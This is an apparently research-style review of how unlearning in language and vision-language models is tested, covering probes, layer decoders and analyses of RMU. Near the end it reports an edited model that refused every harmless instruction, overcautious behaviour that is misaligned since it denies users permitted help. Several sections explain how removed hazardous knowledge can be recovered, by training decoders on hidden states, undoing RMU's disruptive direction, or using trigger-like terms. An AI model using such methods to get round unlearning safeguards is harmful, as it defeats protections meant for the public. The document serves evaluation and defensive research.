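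Before drawing that conclusion, the tester has to check how many questions the model answered. A model that gives a valid answer to only 40% of the questions, and guesses among the four options each time, will score about 10% overall even if it knows nothing. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports both overall accuracy and accuracy on the questions the model answered, and uses a statistical test to check whether the answers are random. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing the scores the model gives to the four answer letters and taking the highest as its answer, since this produces an answer to every question.

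Adding an "I don't know" option also changes the calculation. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) includes one as option E, and in one version of the prompt reminds the model to choose it when it isn't confident. A model that always chose E would score 0%, which would be honest if it really didn't know the answers. The tester should therefore look only at the questions on which the model chose A to D.

Tempting wrong answers, such as common misconceptions, can also push a model that doesn't know the answer below 25%. A reference model would tend to choose these answers too, so comparing the two models accounts for this effect. In yes/no tests, an uneven mix of true and false statements can have a similar effect. Paul and colleagues' model got only 33% of the true/false questions right in the set used for unlearning, well below 50%, but a tendency to answer "false" could be enough to explain this.

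Even a genuine score below chance doesn't show where the information came from. Gradient ascent and NPO train on the right answers to make them less likely, so the edit could teach a model which answers to avoid. To check, a researcher could apply the same edit to a reference model that never learned the material. If its score also drops far below chance, the edit has supplied the information. The information could leak whether it came from the original training or from the edit.

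### Models that read pictures

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so a tester can show them a picture of the erased person or object. Multiple-choice questions about pictures have the same weaknesses as other multiple-choice questions. The model Chandak and colleagues trained scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a picture exam with ten options per question, without seeing the pictures or the questions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the order of the options and how the model splits them into tokens can also bias the result.

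*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what edited models recognize by sight with what they know by name. Its benchmark, GEMMU, contains 139 real concepts: people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Some questions show a picture of the concept, while others name it without a picture. The researchers split each concept's examples between unlearning and testing in a 5-to-10 ratio, so that a model could not appear to have forgotten a landmark just because it had unlearned particular photographs. They also tuned the settings of each unlearning method separately.

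After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at choosing the right answer about pictures of the erased concepts fell from 88.82% to 2.48%. When the questions named the concepts instead, its accuracy fell only from 86.32% to 83.91%. The model could still interpret pictures, since it scored 84.34% on pictures of the concepts it was meant to keep. A tester who used only pictures would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning was almost perfect.

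The model's score of 2.48% is lower than guessing would give on any question with up to 40 options, so the model was either avoiding the right answers or failing to give valid ones. The second seems more likely, because RMU scrambles hidden states and the model did just as badly at filling in blanks about the pictures (1.66%). Either way, it doesn't behave like a model that never learned the concept and is guessing.

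The result depends strongly on the method. Chew and colleagues also measured how much of the original performance each method removed, averaged over questions that asked the model to choose an answer, fill in a blank or answer freely. The table shows five of the nine methods. GADiff is gradient difference, GA is gradient ascent alone, and KL Min is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on the retain set. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.

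| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, picture | LLaVA-1.5-7B, name | Qwen3-VL-8B, picture | Qwen3-VL-8B, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 95% | 13% | 96% | 2% |
| SCRUB | 77% | 15% | 98% | 59% |
| GADiff | 93% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| GA | 34% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| KL Min | 45% | 71% | 2% | 3% |

Chew and colleagues say that RMU and SCRUB remove the association between a concept's appearance and the knowledge about it, whereas GADiff removes the whole concept. GADiff also did a lot of damage to the retained concepts, lowering Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of them from 87% to 57%. Chew and colleagues' description of RMU fits the data, but questions that name Tokyo Tower test whether the model knows facts about it, not what it looks like. The results would be the same whether RMU erased the tower's appearance and kept the facts or only blocked the connection between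 the two.

In some models, unlearning weakens recognition of a concept's name more than recognition of its picture. For *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) invented 20 characters and logos and taught them to two vision-language models. This let them test the removal of copyrighted material without using copyrighted works. Their benchmark has 2,420 questions, such as what a character's primary ability is, and identifies the character by either name or picture. The models answer in their own words, and the score depends on how many expected keywords the answer contains.

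In LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent removed 82% of the expected keywords from answers to the questions used for unlearning, and 86% with new pictures and wordings. A method that trains the model to prefer refusals removed only about 10% in both cases. Gradient ascent also made answers about the retained characters much worse. Gradient ascent and a version with a penalty like that of KL Min were both considerably more effective on questions with a name than on questions with a picture. In GEMMU, both methods were also more effective on questions with a name in LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though the concepts are real and the model had learned them in its original training. Testing these models only by name would therefore overstate how much they had forgotten, whereas with RMU, testing only with pictures overstates it.

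The direction of a question, from person to detail or from detail to person, can matter as much as whether it uses pictures. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught six vision-language models about 60 invented people, each with 24 images and a set of personal details, and then tried to make the models forget up to five of the people. They tested the models with 4,860 questions that required naming a detail about a person, naming the person a detail belongs to, judging whether two pieces of evidence concern the same person, or drawing a conclusion from several clues.

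For one method, which changes selected weights in the language part of the model, the researchers looked at details that the model had answered correctly in both directions before the edit. When asked for the detail after the edit, the three sizes of Qwen3-VL gave it 17%, 40% and 4% of the time. When asked whose detail it was, they named the person 67%, 100% and 60% of the time. Some other models answered the reverse questions correctly less often than the direct ones, so reverse questions are not always the more sensitive test.

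The original models in this study had never seen the invented people, so they are a natural reference for the edited models. Sun and colleagues emphasize that models could still combine clues about a person after losing direct access to the details. The evidence is strong for the 4-billion-parameter model, which answered 76% of the questions that required combining clues after the edit, compared with 24% for the original model. The edited 8-billion-parameter model scored 33% and the original scored 29%, so nearly all of the remaining success needs no memory of the person. The edited models also almost always got a person's medication right, but this result needs the same caution because the correct answer was "none" for 41 of the 60 people.

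Sun and colleagues also report that unlearning can make a model better at linking two pieces of evidence to the same person. On the smallest Qwen3-VL model, the share of correct links for the erased people rose from 43% to 93%. But the right answer to every question was yes, and the score for the retained people also rose, from 34% to 74%, so unlearning may have just made the model more likely to answer yes. On the largest model, the score rose from 65% to 78% for the erased people but fell from 52% to 30% for the retained people, which a general bias toward yes can't explain. Adding pairs of evidence from different people, where the right answer is no, would show whether the model really links evidence from the same person.

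Failing to recognize a concept therefore doesn't prove that a model has forgotten it. The RMU model failed almost every question about pictures of the erased concepts but could still answer most questions that referred to them by name. Other edited models couldn't give a person's details but could identify the person from those details. At a minimum, a tester should ask about the same knowledge by name and by picture, in both directions, and with and without answer choices. Even if the model fails all of these tests, its hidden states may still contain information that questions can't detect.

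## Reading the hidden states: what probes find and what they cannot show

A model may compute an answer in its middle layers but lose it before the output. To look for it, a researcher can record the hidden states while the edited model processes a question, then train a probe to predict the answer from those states. The model's weights stay fixed during this training.

### How to train a linear probe

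The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p could be the probability that a proposed answer is right. A full test of an edited model would go as follows:

1. Run the model on many questions from the forget set, each followed once by the right answer and once by a wrong one. Save the hidden state at the last token, for every layer.
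2. Divide the facts into a training set and a test set, so that no fact appears in both, even in different words.
3. For each layer, find the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones in the training set.
4. Measure how often the probe is correct on the test set, where guessing scores 50%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times as a control task, with the training labels shuffled so that they mean nothing. This shows how high a probe can score by luck.
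6. Repeat the whole procedure on a reference model, with a new probe.

The separate test set is essential because a probe has so many weights. Each hidden state in Llama 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe of that size can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 4,000 examples. A perfect score on the training set is therefore not evidence that the model has the knowledge.

Testing a probe on new facts also limits what it can find. Its training data does not include the right answers to the test questions, so it succeeds only if the hidden states mark right answers in a similar way for different facts.

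In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) gave an early example of a probe succeeding where the model failed. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then tried to make it forget the tasks by training it on random labels. On some tasks, its accuracy on new questions fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a linear probe on the fifth-last layer could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before the random-label training.

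Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was shallow, which seems right as far as the hidden states go. But they were removing skills rather than facts, and they trained the probe on correctly labeled examples of each task, so some of the skill may have come from that training. They compared the probe's accuracy with its accuracy before the forgetting, which doesn't show how well it would do on a model that had never learned the task.

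### What a probe finds in a model that never learned

A probe can do surprisingly well on a reference model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed the airplane class from a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. They then trained a linear probe on the network's hidden states, using the original labels for all ten classes. The table shows how many of the airplanes the network and the probe each classified correctly. SCRUB, SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P are unlearning methods.

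| Network | Network's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

The probe reached 45% on a network retrained without airplanes, where guessing among ten classes would score 10%. The features that distinguish birds from ships presumably help it recognize airplanes too. Yong and colleagues also scored the probe on the forget set, whose airplanes it had trained on. Both effects apply to the retrained network as well, so comparing the edited networks with it largely corrects for them. The further 25 to 38 points that the probe gained with SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-P still need explaining.

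A high probe score did not always mean that the network could easily relearn the class. Yong and colleagues trained some of the networks again on five airplane pictures. The Amnesiac network had a probe score of 75% but failed to reach 90% accuracy on new airplanes in any of three runs. The SCRUB network's probe score was close to the retrained network's, yet it reached 90% about ten times as fast as the retrained networks that succeeded. But by then it misclassified every picture from the other classes, so it had probably just started to call everything an airplane.

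Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They used linear probes to predict whether a question from TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, belonged to the forget set. They paired a probe on the original model with one on the edited model to estimate how much information about forget-set membership the two models share. For a Llama model, the estimate was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the forget set.

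The exact values may be inaccurate. Goel and colleagues also estimated how much information each edit removed. By their equations, the removed and remaining information should add up to the amount in the original model, which is the same for every method. For Llama, however, the total ranges from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 bits with RMU. Errors of that size are too small to account for the gap between gradient ascent and retraining, but they make the ranking of the better methods uncertain.

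These probes also detect whether a question belongs to the forget set, not what its answer is. A model could easily lose the answer and still encode that the question belongs to the set. The measure still has some practical value, because it correlated (0.45 to 0.71) with the success of two attacks that try to recover removed knowledge.

### Training a decoder at every layer

To test whether the answers themselves survive, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that write text. They copied the edited model's output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token, and attached the copy to an earlier layer. They trained one such decoder for each layer on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set and had it answer the other 20%.

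On TOFU, the decoders revealed more of the unlearned content than the model's own output did for almost all the unlearning methods. On the MUSE news articles, NPO reduced the output's score for repeating the text from 56.3 to 0.3, yet decoders at several layers could still reproduce a significant part of the text. On WMDP biology questions rewritten as open questions, models edited with NPO, its variant SimNPO and gradient difference revealed almost nothing in their output, but the decoders again recovered a substantial amount.

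One example is the question about Elton John's stag party, for which the right answer is 2005. The table shows the model's output and the text from a decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Method | Model's output | Decoder at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2004 | 2005 |
| SAM | 2001 - although the article says 2002 | 2005 - Sil sil sil sil sil |
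| SimNPO | 2000 | 2005. Sir Elton and David Furnish |

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and newspapers around the world covered it, so a model that never saw the article in the forget set could still give the right year for the stag party. Asking the same question of a decoder trained on a reference model would show whether the answer came from the article.

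The wider results have the same weakness, because Reisizadeh and colleagues report no retrained reference model and no control task. Their decoders are also large. The output layer in Llama 2 7B connects 4,096 numbers to 32,000 tokens, so each decoder has about 131 million weights. For MUSE, each decoder had only about 80 training questions and 20 test questions. Stopping training early limits how much a decoder can memorize, but with so few test questions, differences of a few points between layers or methods mean little.

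On TOFU, the decoder could also have learned some of the answers from its training data. The forget set contains 400 questions about 20 authors, and the researchers split it by question, so most of the questions about each author would end up in the decoder's training set. If one of those answers mentions a novel's title, the decoder can learn to connect the title with the author and use that connection to answer a test question. Splitting the set by author would prevent this. TOFU also comes with retrained models, so a reference comparison would have been fairly easy.

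### Why a linear probe had missed the leak in RMU

RMU, which distorts the hidden states directly, had looked good in an earlier test, where linear probes on the edited model's hidden states did little better than chance at predicting which of the four options in a WMDP question was right. RMU also had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues compare, at 31% against 42% for SimNPO and 43% for NPO. But with the decoders, it leaked substantially more than either.

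Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that an edit can make a model fail a multiple-choice test just by disturbing the ranking of a few candidates at one position. A decoder has many more chances to find the answer, since it reads the hidden state at every token it writes. Fan and colleagues' RMU model fits this explanation, because it failed at multiple choice but could still answer some questions asked without options.

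Both probes multiply each hidden state by a table of weights, so the difference is not that one is linear and the other isn't. But the decoder has thousands of times as many weights as the probe that chooses among four options, and the text it has written so far goes back through the network before each new token. It also sees a different prompt, without the list of options, and the grading gives credit for partly correct answers. Any of these could account for some of the leak. Since the decoder trained on other WMDP answers, some of the partial credit may even reflect what it learned about the subject there.

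### How the output can ignore part of the hidden state

Reisizadeh and colleagues' Theorem 1 builds on the way softmax cancels an equal shift in all the scores. Suppose the last hidden state has just two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and the vocabulary has three tokens. The output layer calculates their scores as follows:

- 2004: 2r₁ + 3r₂
- 2005: r₁ + 3r₂
- 2006: 3r₂

Now let r₁ always be 1, while r₂ is −1 if the right answer is 2004 and 1 if it is 2005.

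| Right answer | Hidden state | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | (1, −1) | −1, −2, −3 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 2005 | (1, 1) | 5, 4, 3 | 67%, 24%, 9% |

Changing r₂ from −1 to 1 raises every score by 6, so the probabilities stay the same and the model gives 2004 the highest probability in both cases. No prompt that leads to these hidden states could reveal the right answer through the output. A probe that uses the sign of r₂ identifies the right answer every time.

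The theorem also covers output layers that are only approximately insensitive to a direction. A direction is ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes all the scores by the same amount, to within ε. The information about the answer in the output is then at most ε² times the variance of the signal along that direction. If the weight of r₂ in the score for 2005 were 3.1 instead of 3, ε would be 0.05 and the variance 1, so the output could contain at most 0.0025 nats, or about 0.004 bits, of information about the answer. The probability of 2005 would change only from 23% to 26%.

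By the theorem, the hidden state contains at least ½ log₂(1 + N/τ²) bits of information about the answer, where N measures the spread of the signal and τ² is the variance of the random noise around it. If N is three times τ², the minimum is one bit. This minimum doesn't depend on the output layer, so it stays the same as ε shrinks to zero. However, the formula assumes that the signal varies continuously. When there are only a few possible answers, such as three different years, N is zero and so is the minimum, even though the example shows that the hidden state can still contain the information.

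The theorem shows that this kind of hiding is possible, but not that unlearning causes it. It also applies to the last hidden state, while the decoder in the stag party example was three layers earlier, so the later layers may have changed or overwritten the answer before it reached the output.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) supports that second possibility. It compares the hidden states for the same input before and after unlearning, and finds that they point in almost the same direction through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that the knowledge stays largely intact and that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns it into output. The similarity alone doesn't prove this, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ by about 14% of their length, and removing one fact may change a hidden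 state by less than that.

### Whether a probe detects memory or wording

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for a general sign of memorization instead of particular answers. They began with unedited models that can recite texts such as software licenses. For each text, they wrote a similar one that the model had not memorized. For example, the MIT license begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its counterpart begins "Permission is explicitly denied". They trained a linear probe to separate the memorized texts from their counterparts, leaving out one pair for testing, and repeated this until every pair had been the test pair.

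In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the probe classified 99% of the left-out examples correctly at the last layer. Rupa and Andy ran more controls than the researchers in the other studies. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 55%. When it had to separate two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorized, it scored 46%. These results suggest the probe had found something that memorized texts have in common.

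Some of the signal still came from wording. On the texts used for this comparison, the main score exceeded the paraphrase score by an average of 32 points across the layers of Pythia-70M, and by 19 points in a copy with random weights, which can't have memorized anything. By the last layer, this gap had disappeared in the random network but was still 24 points in the trained model. When memorized and control texts shared a beginning and had matching vocabulary, the probe's accuracy was between 59% and 73%.

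Rupa and Andy then tested unlearning on a tiny model they had trained to complete a phrase with a secret number, 88492. They applied five methods, four of which made the secret very unlikely. NPO reduced its probability to less than one in a trillion. The probe scored 1.000 after all five methods, meaning it was always right.

That perfect score is little evidence of memory. This model had only one secret, so there was no other secret to hold out for the test. Rupa and Andy say the probe was saturated by construction in eight similar models, each with its own secret. They also had the probe compare "Orion is 88492" with "Orion is 12345". It scored 1.000 again, which they take as evidence that it was not reading the number, but the number is the only difference between the two phrases. When they erased the model's input vectors for the characters in the secret, the probe's score fell to 50%,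 as it would if the probe had been reading those characters.

They also retrained edited versions of the tiny model on the secret until the secret's probability passed 90%. This took one to three steps, depending on which part they had edited, compared with two for the unedited model. The edits clearly did not make the secret hard to restore. But the unedited model had already learned the secret, so it is unclear why it needed any steps. They also don't report how many steps a model never trained on the secret would need. A model this small might learn five digits almost as quickly from scratch, in which case the earlier training would make relearning little or no faster.

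A second tiny model gives better evidence because it had nine secrets, so the probe could train on eight and test on the ninth. For comparison, the researchers trained a clean model on the same prefixes but changed the endings every time, so it had nothing fixed to memorize. They then trained the model with the secrets to imitate the clean model's output. The probability of the secrets fell from 98% to 0.003%. The probe's best score across layers was still 0.922, compared with 0.661 on the clean model, so imitating the clean model's output had not made the hidden states look like the clean model's.

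The results for unlearning in Pythia-70M are less certain, because the test was too small to show much about what the unlearning removed. The probe scored 0.929 on the original model, and the same after gradient ascent, NPO and training to answer "I don't know". After RMU it scored 0.857. The test used seven memorized texts and seven controls, so these scores mean 13 and 12 right out of 14, a difference of one text. With meaningless labels, the probe can also score 0.929 at the best of five layers about one time in twenty.

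### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The studies differ in which objections they can answer:

| Objection | Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the answer from its own training data | Hold out whole facts and repeat the test on a reference model | Rupa and Andy, in the nine-secret model; Yong and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used reference models |
| The probe responds to wording | Use paraphrases and a network with random weights | Rupa and Andy, in unedited models |
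| The model doesn't use the information | Remove it and see whether the output changes | Rupa and Andy, in an unedited model |
| A failed probe is too weak | Check it on the original model and try other kinds of probe | Rupa and Andy; Reisizadeh and colleagues tried a different kind |

To test whether Pythia-70M uses what the probe reads, Rupa and Andy removed it at one layer. They replaced each hidden state h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. This sets the part of h along ŵ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

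The probe's advantage over the paraphrase control at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model went on reciting the memorized texts. The average probability of each token fell by at most 11%, so the model hardly needed the information the probe was using. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, which may have helped the model a little. Still, the result shows that a probe can detect that a text is memorized without finding what the model uses to recite it. If the same signal remains after unlearning, the model may or may not still be able to recite the text.

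A decoder that writes out the right answer is more direct evidence, at least for someone worried about attackers. An attacker with the weights can train a decoder too, so it doesn't matter whether the model itself would have used the information. But the attacker would need some of the removed answers to train the decoder, and its output would be a real leak only if it did better than a decoder trained on a reference model.

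### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence of forgetting. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to repeat a new string almost perfectly, but the probe they had trained on naturally memorized texts scored 50% on it at every layer but one, where it scored 52%. The model had memorized the string, but its hidden states lacked the pattern the probe had learned to detect. Benchmarks like TOFU call for similar caution because researchers add the facts in a late round of training. A probe that works on those facts may not work on older ones, and vice versa.

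A probe can even score zero because the hidden states still contain the information. Rupa and Andy developed an unlearning method, PGA, that trains the model to remove the difference between memorized and control texts along the direction a probe uses. When they fitted a new probe to the last layer afterward, it classified every left-out text incorrectly, so reversing its answers would make them all correct.

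They therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy. This correction raises the chance level, because it turns scores below 50% into scores above it. With seven pairs of texts, a probe with no information scores about 66% on average. The shuffled-label control needs the same correction, or a probe with no information will seem to beat chance.

Training a model to defeat one probe may leave the information readable by another. A version of PGA aimed at the average hidden state over all tokens brought a new linear probe down to 0.548 at one layer, no better than chance, but the best of eight kinds of classifier scored 0.789 there. Some of that could be luck, given so few texts and eight attempts, but claims of erasure need this kind of check. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own unlearning method, PARS, trains the model against decoders at several layers, so it also needs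 to be checked with probes it did not train against.

More powerful probes bring back the first problem, since they can also learn more from their own training data. A tester can deal with this by running every probe on the original model, the edited model and the reference model. If a probe can't find the knowledge in the original model, its failure on the edited one is no evidence that the knowledge was removed. If it can, its score on the reference model shows how much of its success comes from general features and its own training. There is good evidence that the hidden states no longer carry the removed material on the questions tested only if several kinds of probe score about the same on the edited model as on the reference model.

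## Why a selective block may need to detect what it blocks

For some edits, we can predict without probes that the model will still be able to detect the blocked topic. If an edited model produces gibberish whenever a question touches on bioweapons and behaves as before on everything else, some part of it must respond differently to questions about bioweapons. Such an edit can't remove the model's ability to detect the topic, because the block depends on it.

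In symbols, let h(x) be the original model's hidden state for a prompt x. A conditional block changes it to

h(x) + s(x)·d

where d is a disturbance that ruins the answer, and s(x) is close to 1 for forbidden prompts and close to 0 for all others. The function s is a detector, even if it has no single location and the work is spread over many weights.

### When the argument fails

If someone tears a page out of a phone book, readers can no longer look up the names on that page but can still look up all the others, even though nothing in the book detects the missing names. By contrast, a receptionist who has the whole book but has been told not to give out one number has to notice when a caller asks for it.

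A model that lacks the facts processes a question about an unknown author like any other question and produces a plausible wrong answer, as the TOFU reference models do. These models also differ from the original mainly on the forget set, so a difference confined to one topic doesn't show that a model contains a detector. A distinctive response, such as gibberish or a refusal, is better evidence of one.

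An edit can also suppress an output for every input. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in a tiny network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They used two ways of training it to stop outputting one feature, B, and measured how well the output still separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

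Freezing the compressing layer left the B output almost completely inactive, with a score of 0.505. The four numbers still carried information about B, however, and resetting a single value near the output raised the score to 0.815. When the first layer could change as fast as the rest, the same reset did not help (0.501), and a linear probe's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes still found traces of B. The two networks look the same from outside, but only the first kept most of its information about B.

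Part of that loss was a side effect. The features share only four numbers, so B interferes with the others, and training the network on the other 15 outputs alone could weaken B.

Blocking an output in every context is less practical in a language model, because different topics use the same tokens. Making "2005" unlikely everywhere would spoil answers about many other events of that year. To block one fact without affecting others, an edit has to either remove the information or make the block depend on the prompt.

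### Detecting a topic takes little knowledge of it

A block needs one yes/no decision per prompt, which is at most one bit of information and far less than producing an answer requires. A good detector can therefore contain almost no information about the topic.

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) built an extreme example for TOFU. Their filter searches each question and answer for the full names of the authors to forget, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the forget-set questions and none of the others. The filter contains only a list of names, and the model behind it still has all the facts about those authors' lives.

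A detector may respond to something other than the topic. ECO corrupts a prompt's embeddings when a separate classifier flags the prompt. Thaker and colleagues found that an early version of the classifier for WMDP relied on a line that the testing software puts before every question. The line often contained the word "college" for harmless questions and never for hazardous ones. Without the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

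A working block shows that some cue separates the blocked prompts from the rest, but that cue could be a name, a writing style or a quirk of the test. A working block doesn't show that the model could pick the right answer from four options.

### How RMU builds its detector

RMU is the method for which researchers have examined the mechanism most closely, and it remains a common yardstick. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used it as the only comparison method for its two larger models on WMDP. RMU trains the model to minimize this loss, in roughly the notation of Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*:

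L = α_f · E_forget ‖z(x) − c·u‖² + α_r · E_retain ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖²

- z(x) is the hidden state at one chosen layer of the model in training, and z₀(x) is the same hidden state in an unchanged copy of the original.
- u is a random vector of length 1, which the developer draws once and then keeps, and c sets how long the target vector is.
- E_forget and E_retain are averages over text from the forget set and the retain set, and α_f and α_r set how much each term counts.

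The first term is small when forget-set text produces hidden states close to the meaningless vector c·u, and the second is small when retain-set text produces the same hidden states as before. To make both small, the model has to produce different hidden states for the two kinds of text. Successful training therefore produces a detector, since anyone could sort texts by how close their hidden states are to c·u.

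If the first term of RMU's loss reached zero, all forget-set text would have the same hidden state at that layer. The state would contain no information about the text except that it was forbidden, which may help explain why simple probes found so little in RMU models. The facts could still be in the weights of later layers, which RMU doesn't train. Li and colleagues updated only three layers and acknowledged that RMU therefore "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

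Two experiments on a close variant of RMU show that a disturbance lowers accuracy far more when it is tied to the topic. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained Zephyr-7B to add a vector to its hidden states on forget-set text. With one fixed random vector, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new random vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because random directions cancel out on average and the best solution is to leave the hidden states unchanged.

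Another experiment added vectors directly to the hidden states, without training, so the disturbance applied to every prompt. Scores on WMDP and on general knowledge then either both held up or both fell. Such a disturbance can't be selective, so the selectivity must come from what training has taught the model to respond to.

In Li and colleagues' setup, the block probably detected something broader than dangerous biology. The forget set for biology consisted of research papers and the retain set of Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training separated hazardous virology from ordinary virology. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, while its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

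### What comes back when the disturbance is gone

An informal research note on Zephyr-7B gave the first account of this mechanism in July 2024. The RMU model adds a large disruptive signal to its hidden states in hazardous contexts, and the later layers turn the result into gibberish. In other contexts, it adds almost nothing. Undoing the signal mostly restored coherent writing and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

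Researchers express the recovery as a share of the accuracy that the edit removed:

recovery = (accuracy after undoing − accuracy after RMU) / (original accuracy − accuracy after RMU)

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) reports recovering about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity ones. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's published scores from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. Recoveries of that size would raise the scores to about 54% and 35%.

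In an analysis from an undergraduate thesis, duahaulaplanh repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Undoing the signal recovered 74.2% of the gap in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. Undoing a random signal of the same size recovered almost nothing. The signals for the two subjects were very similar, so the model seems to use one disturbance for both.

The thesis then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into features that people can label, to examine what the signal is made of. In the original model, the features most closely tied to the signal's direction were general ones, such as programming concepts and statistical terms. In the RMU model, they included features for words related to infectious diseases. The edit had apparently connected the disturbance to features the model already had for the topic, rather than building a new detector.

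That is the most direct evidence so far for the detector argument, but it comes from one small model and depends on rough labels. Another of the features was about medical imaging, which has little to do with bioweapons.

The evidence that RMU leaves knowledge in place is stronger. The disruptive signal is a single direction, which can't hold the answers to hundreds of questions as a trained decoder could, so the recovered accuracy must come from information still in the model. However, accuracy was measured with multiple-choice questions, so the model mainly regained the ability to recognize correct answers. In the note, the restored model's written answers were coherent but still seemed to differ from the original model's.

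The part that doesn't come back is harder to interpret because it could be real loss or disruption outside this one direction. The thesis calls it deep unlearning but does not identify its mechanism.

### Telling a block from a gap in knowledge

A tester without access to the hidden states can ask about forbidden and permitted material in the same prompt. A model that lacks the forbidden facts should fail only on the questions that need them, while a block may apply to the whole prompt or to none of it.

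Thaker and colleagues paired questions about two TOFU authors, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. In their example, the retrained reference model gave a vague wrong answer about the first author and named the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question, and ECO answered both correctly. A model unlearned with gradient ascent answered the retain-set question about as well with or without the forget-set question beside it, although its answers were worse overall. This pattern fits general damage to the model better than a block triggered by detecting forget-set content.

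They also replaced one wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget set. The unedited Zephyr-7B generally did better after the change, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on nine unlearning methods. Compared with the unedited model, accuracy fell by an average of 23% for RMU and two variants, and by 43% for six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO. The researchers compare the term to a backdoor trigger, a cue that someone has trained a model to respond to in an unusual way. They conclude that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it.

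The results support the comparison with a trigger, but they don't by themselves show that the model still has the knowledge. A model could lose its knowledge of a virus and also be disrupted by the virus's name. For RMU, the further evidence is that accuracy returns when the disturbance is removed. For the preference methods, this test alone doesn't show whether the knowledge remains.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. The same paper found that adding a little random noise to the hidden states for retain-set text during training made the edited models less sensitive to the term. This restored 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 91% for one of the preference methods, while the WMDP scores stayed about the same. The noise makes the block less likely to react to a single word but, by the paper's own account, doesn't erase the knowledge either.

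### Refusal training needs recognition

Developers who train a model to refuse want it to recognize what it refuses. It can't turn down requests for help with a pathogen unless it can distinguish them from requests for help with a biology exam. So if the model still recognizes a topic, that is no sign that refusal training has failed. Yoon and colleagues also classify training a model to answer "I don't know" as refusal, because it sets a policy on when to answer. They classify RMU as obfuscation because it makes the model's answers on the topic unreliable.

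The two approaches have a similar structure and differ mainly in what happens after detection. *Beyond forgetting* nearly turns one into the other by replacing the random vector with one associated with refusal. In Llama-3-8B, this lowered the WMDP score from 58.7% to 31.8%, while a random vector lowered it to 34.0%.

But the model also refused 100% of the harmless instructions in the test, up from 3.8% before the edit. Its general-knowledge score hardly changed, probably because the multiple-choice test doesn't require a written answer. The edit was therefore far less selective than it appeared from its benchmark scores. The detector argument applies only as far as an edit is selective, because a model can refuse everything without detecting anything.

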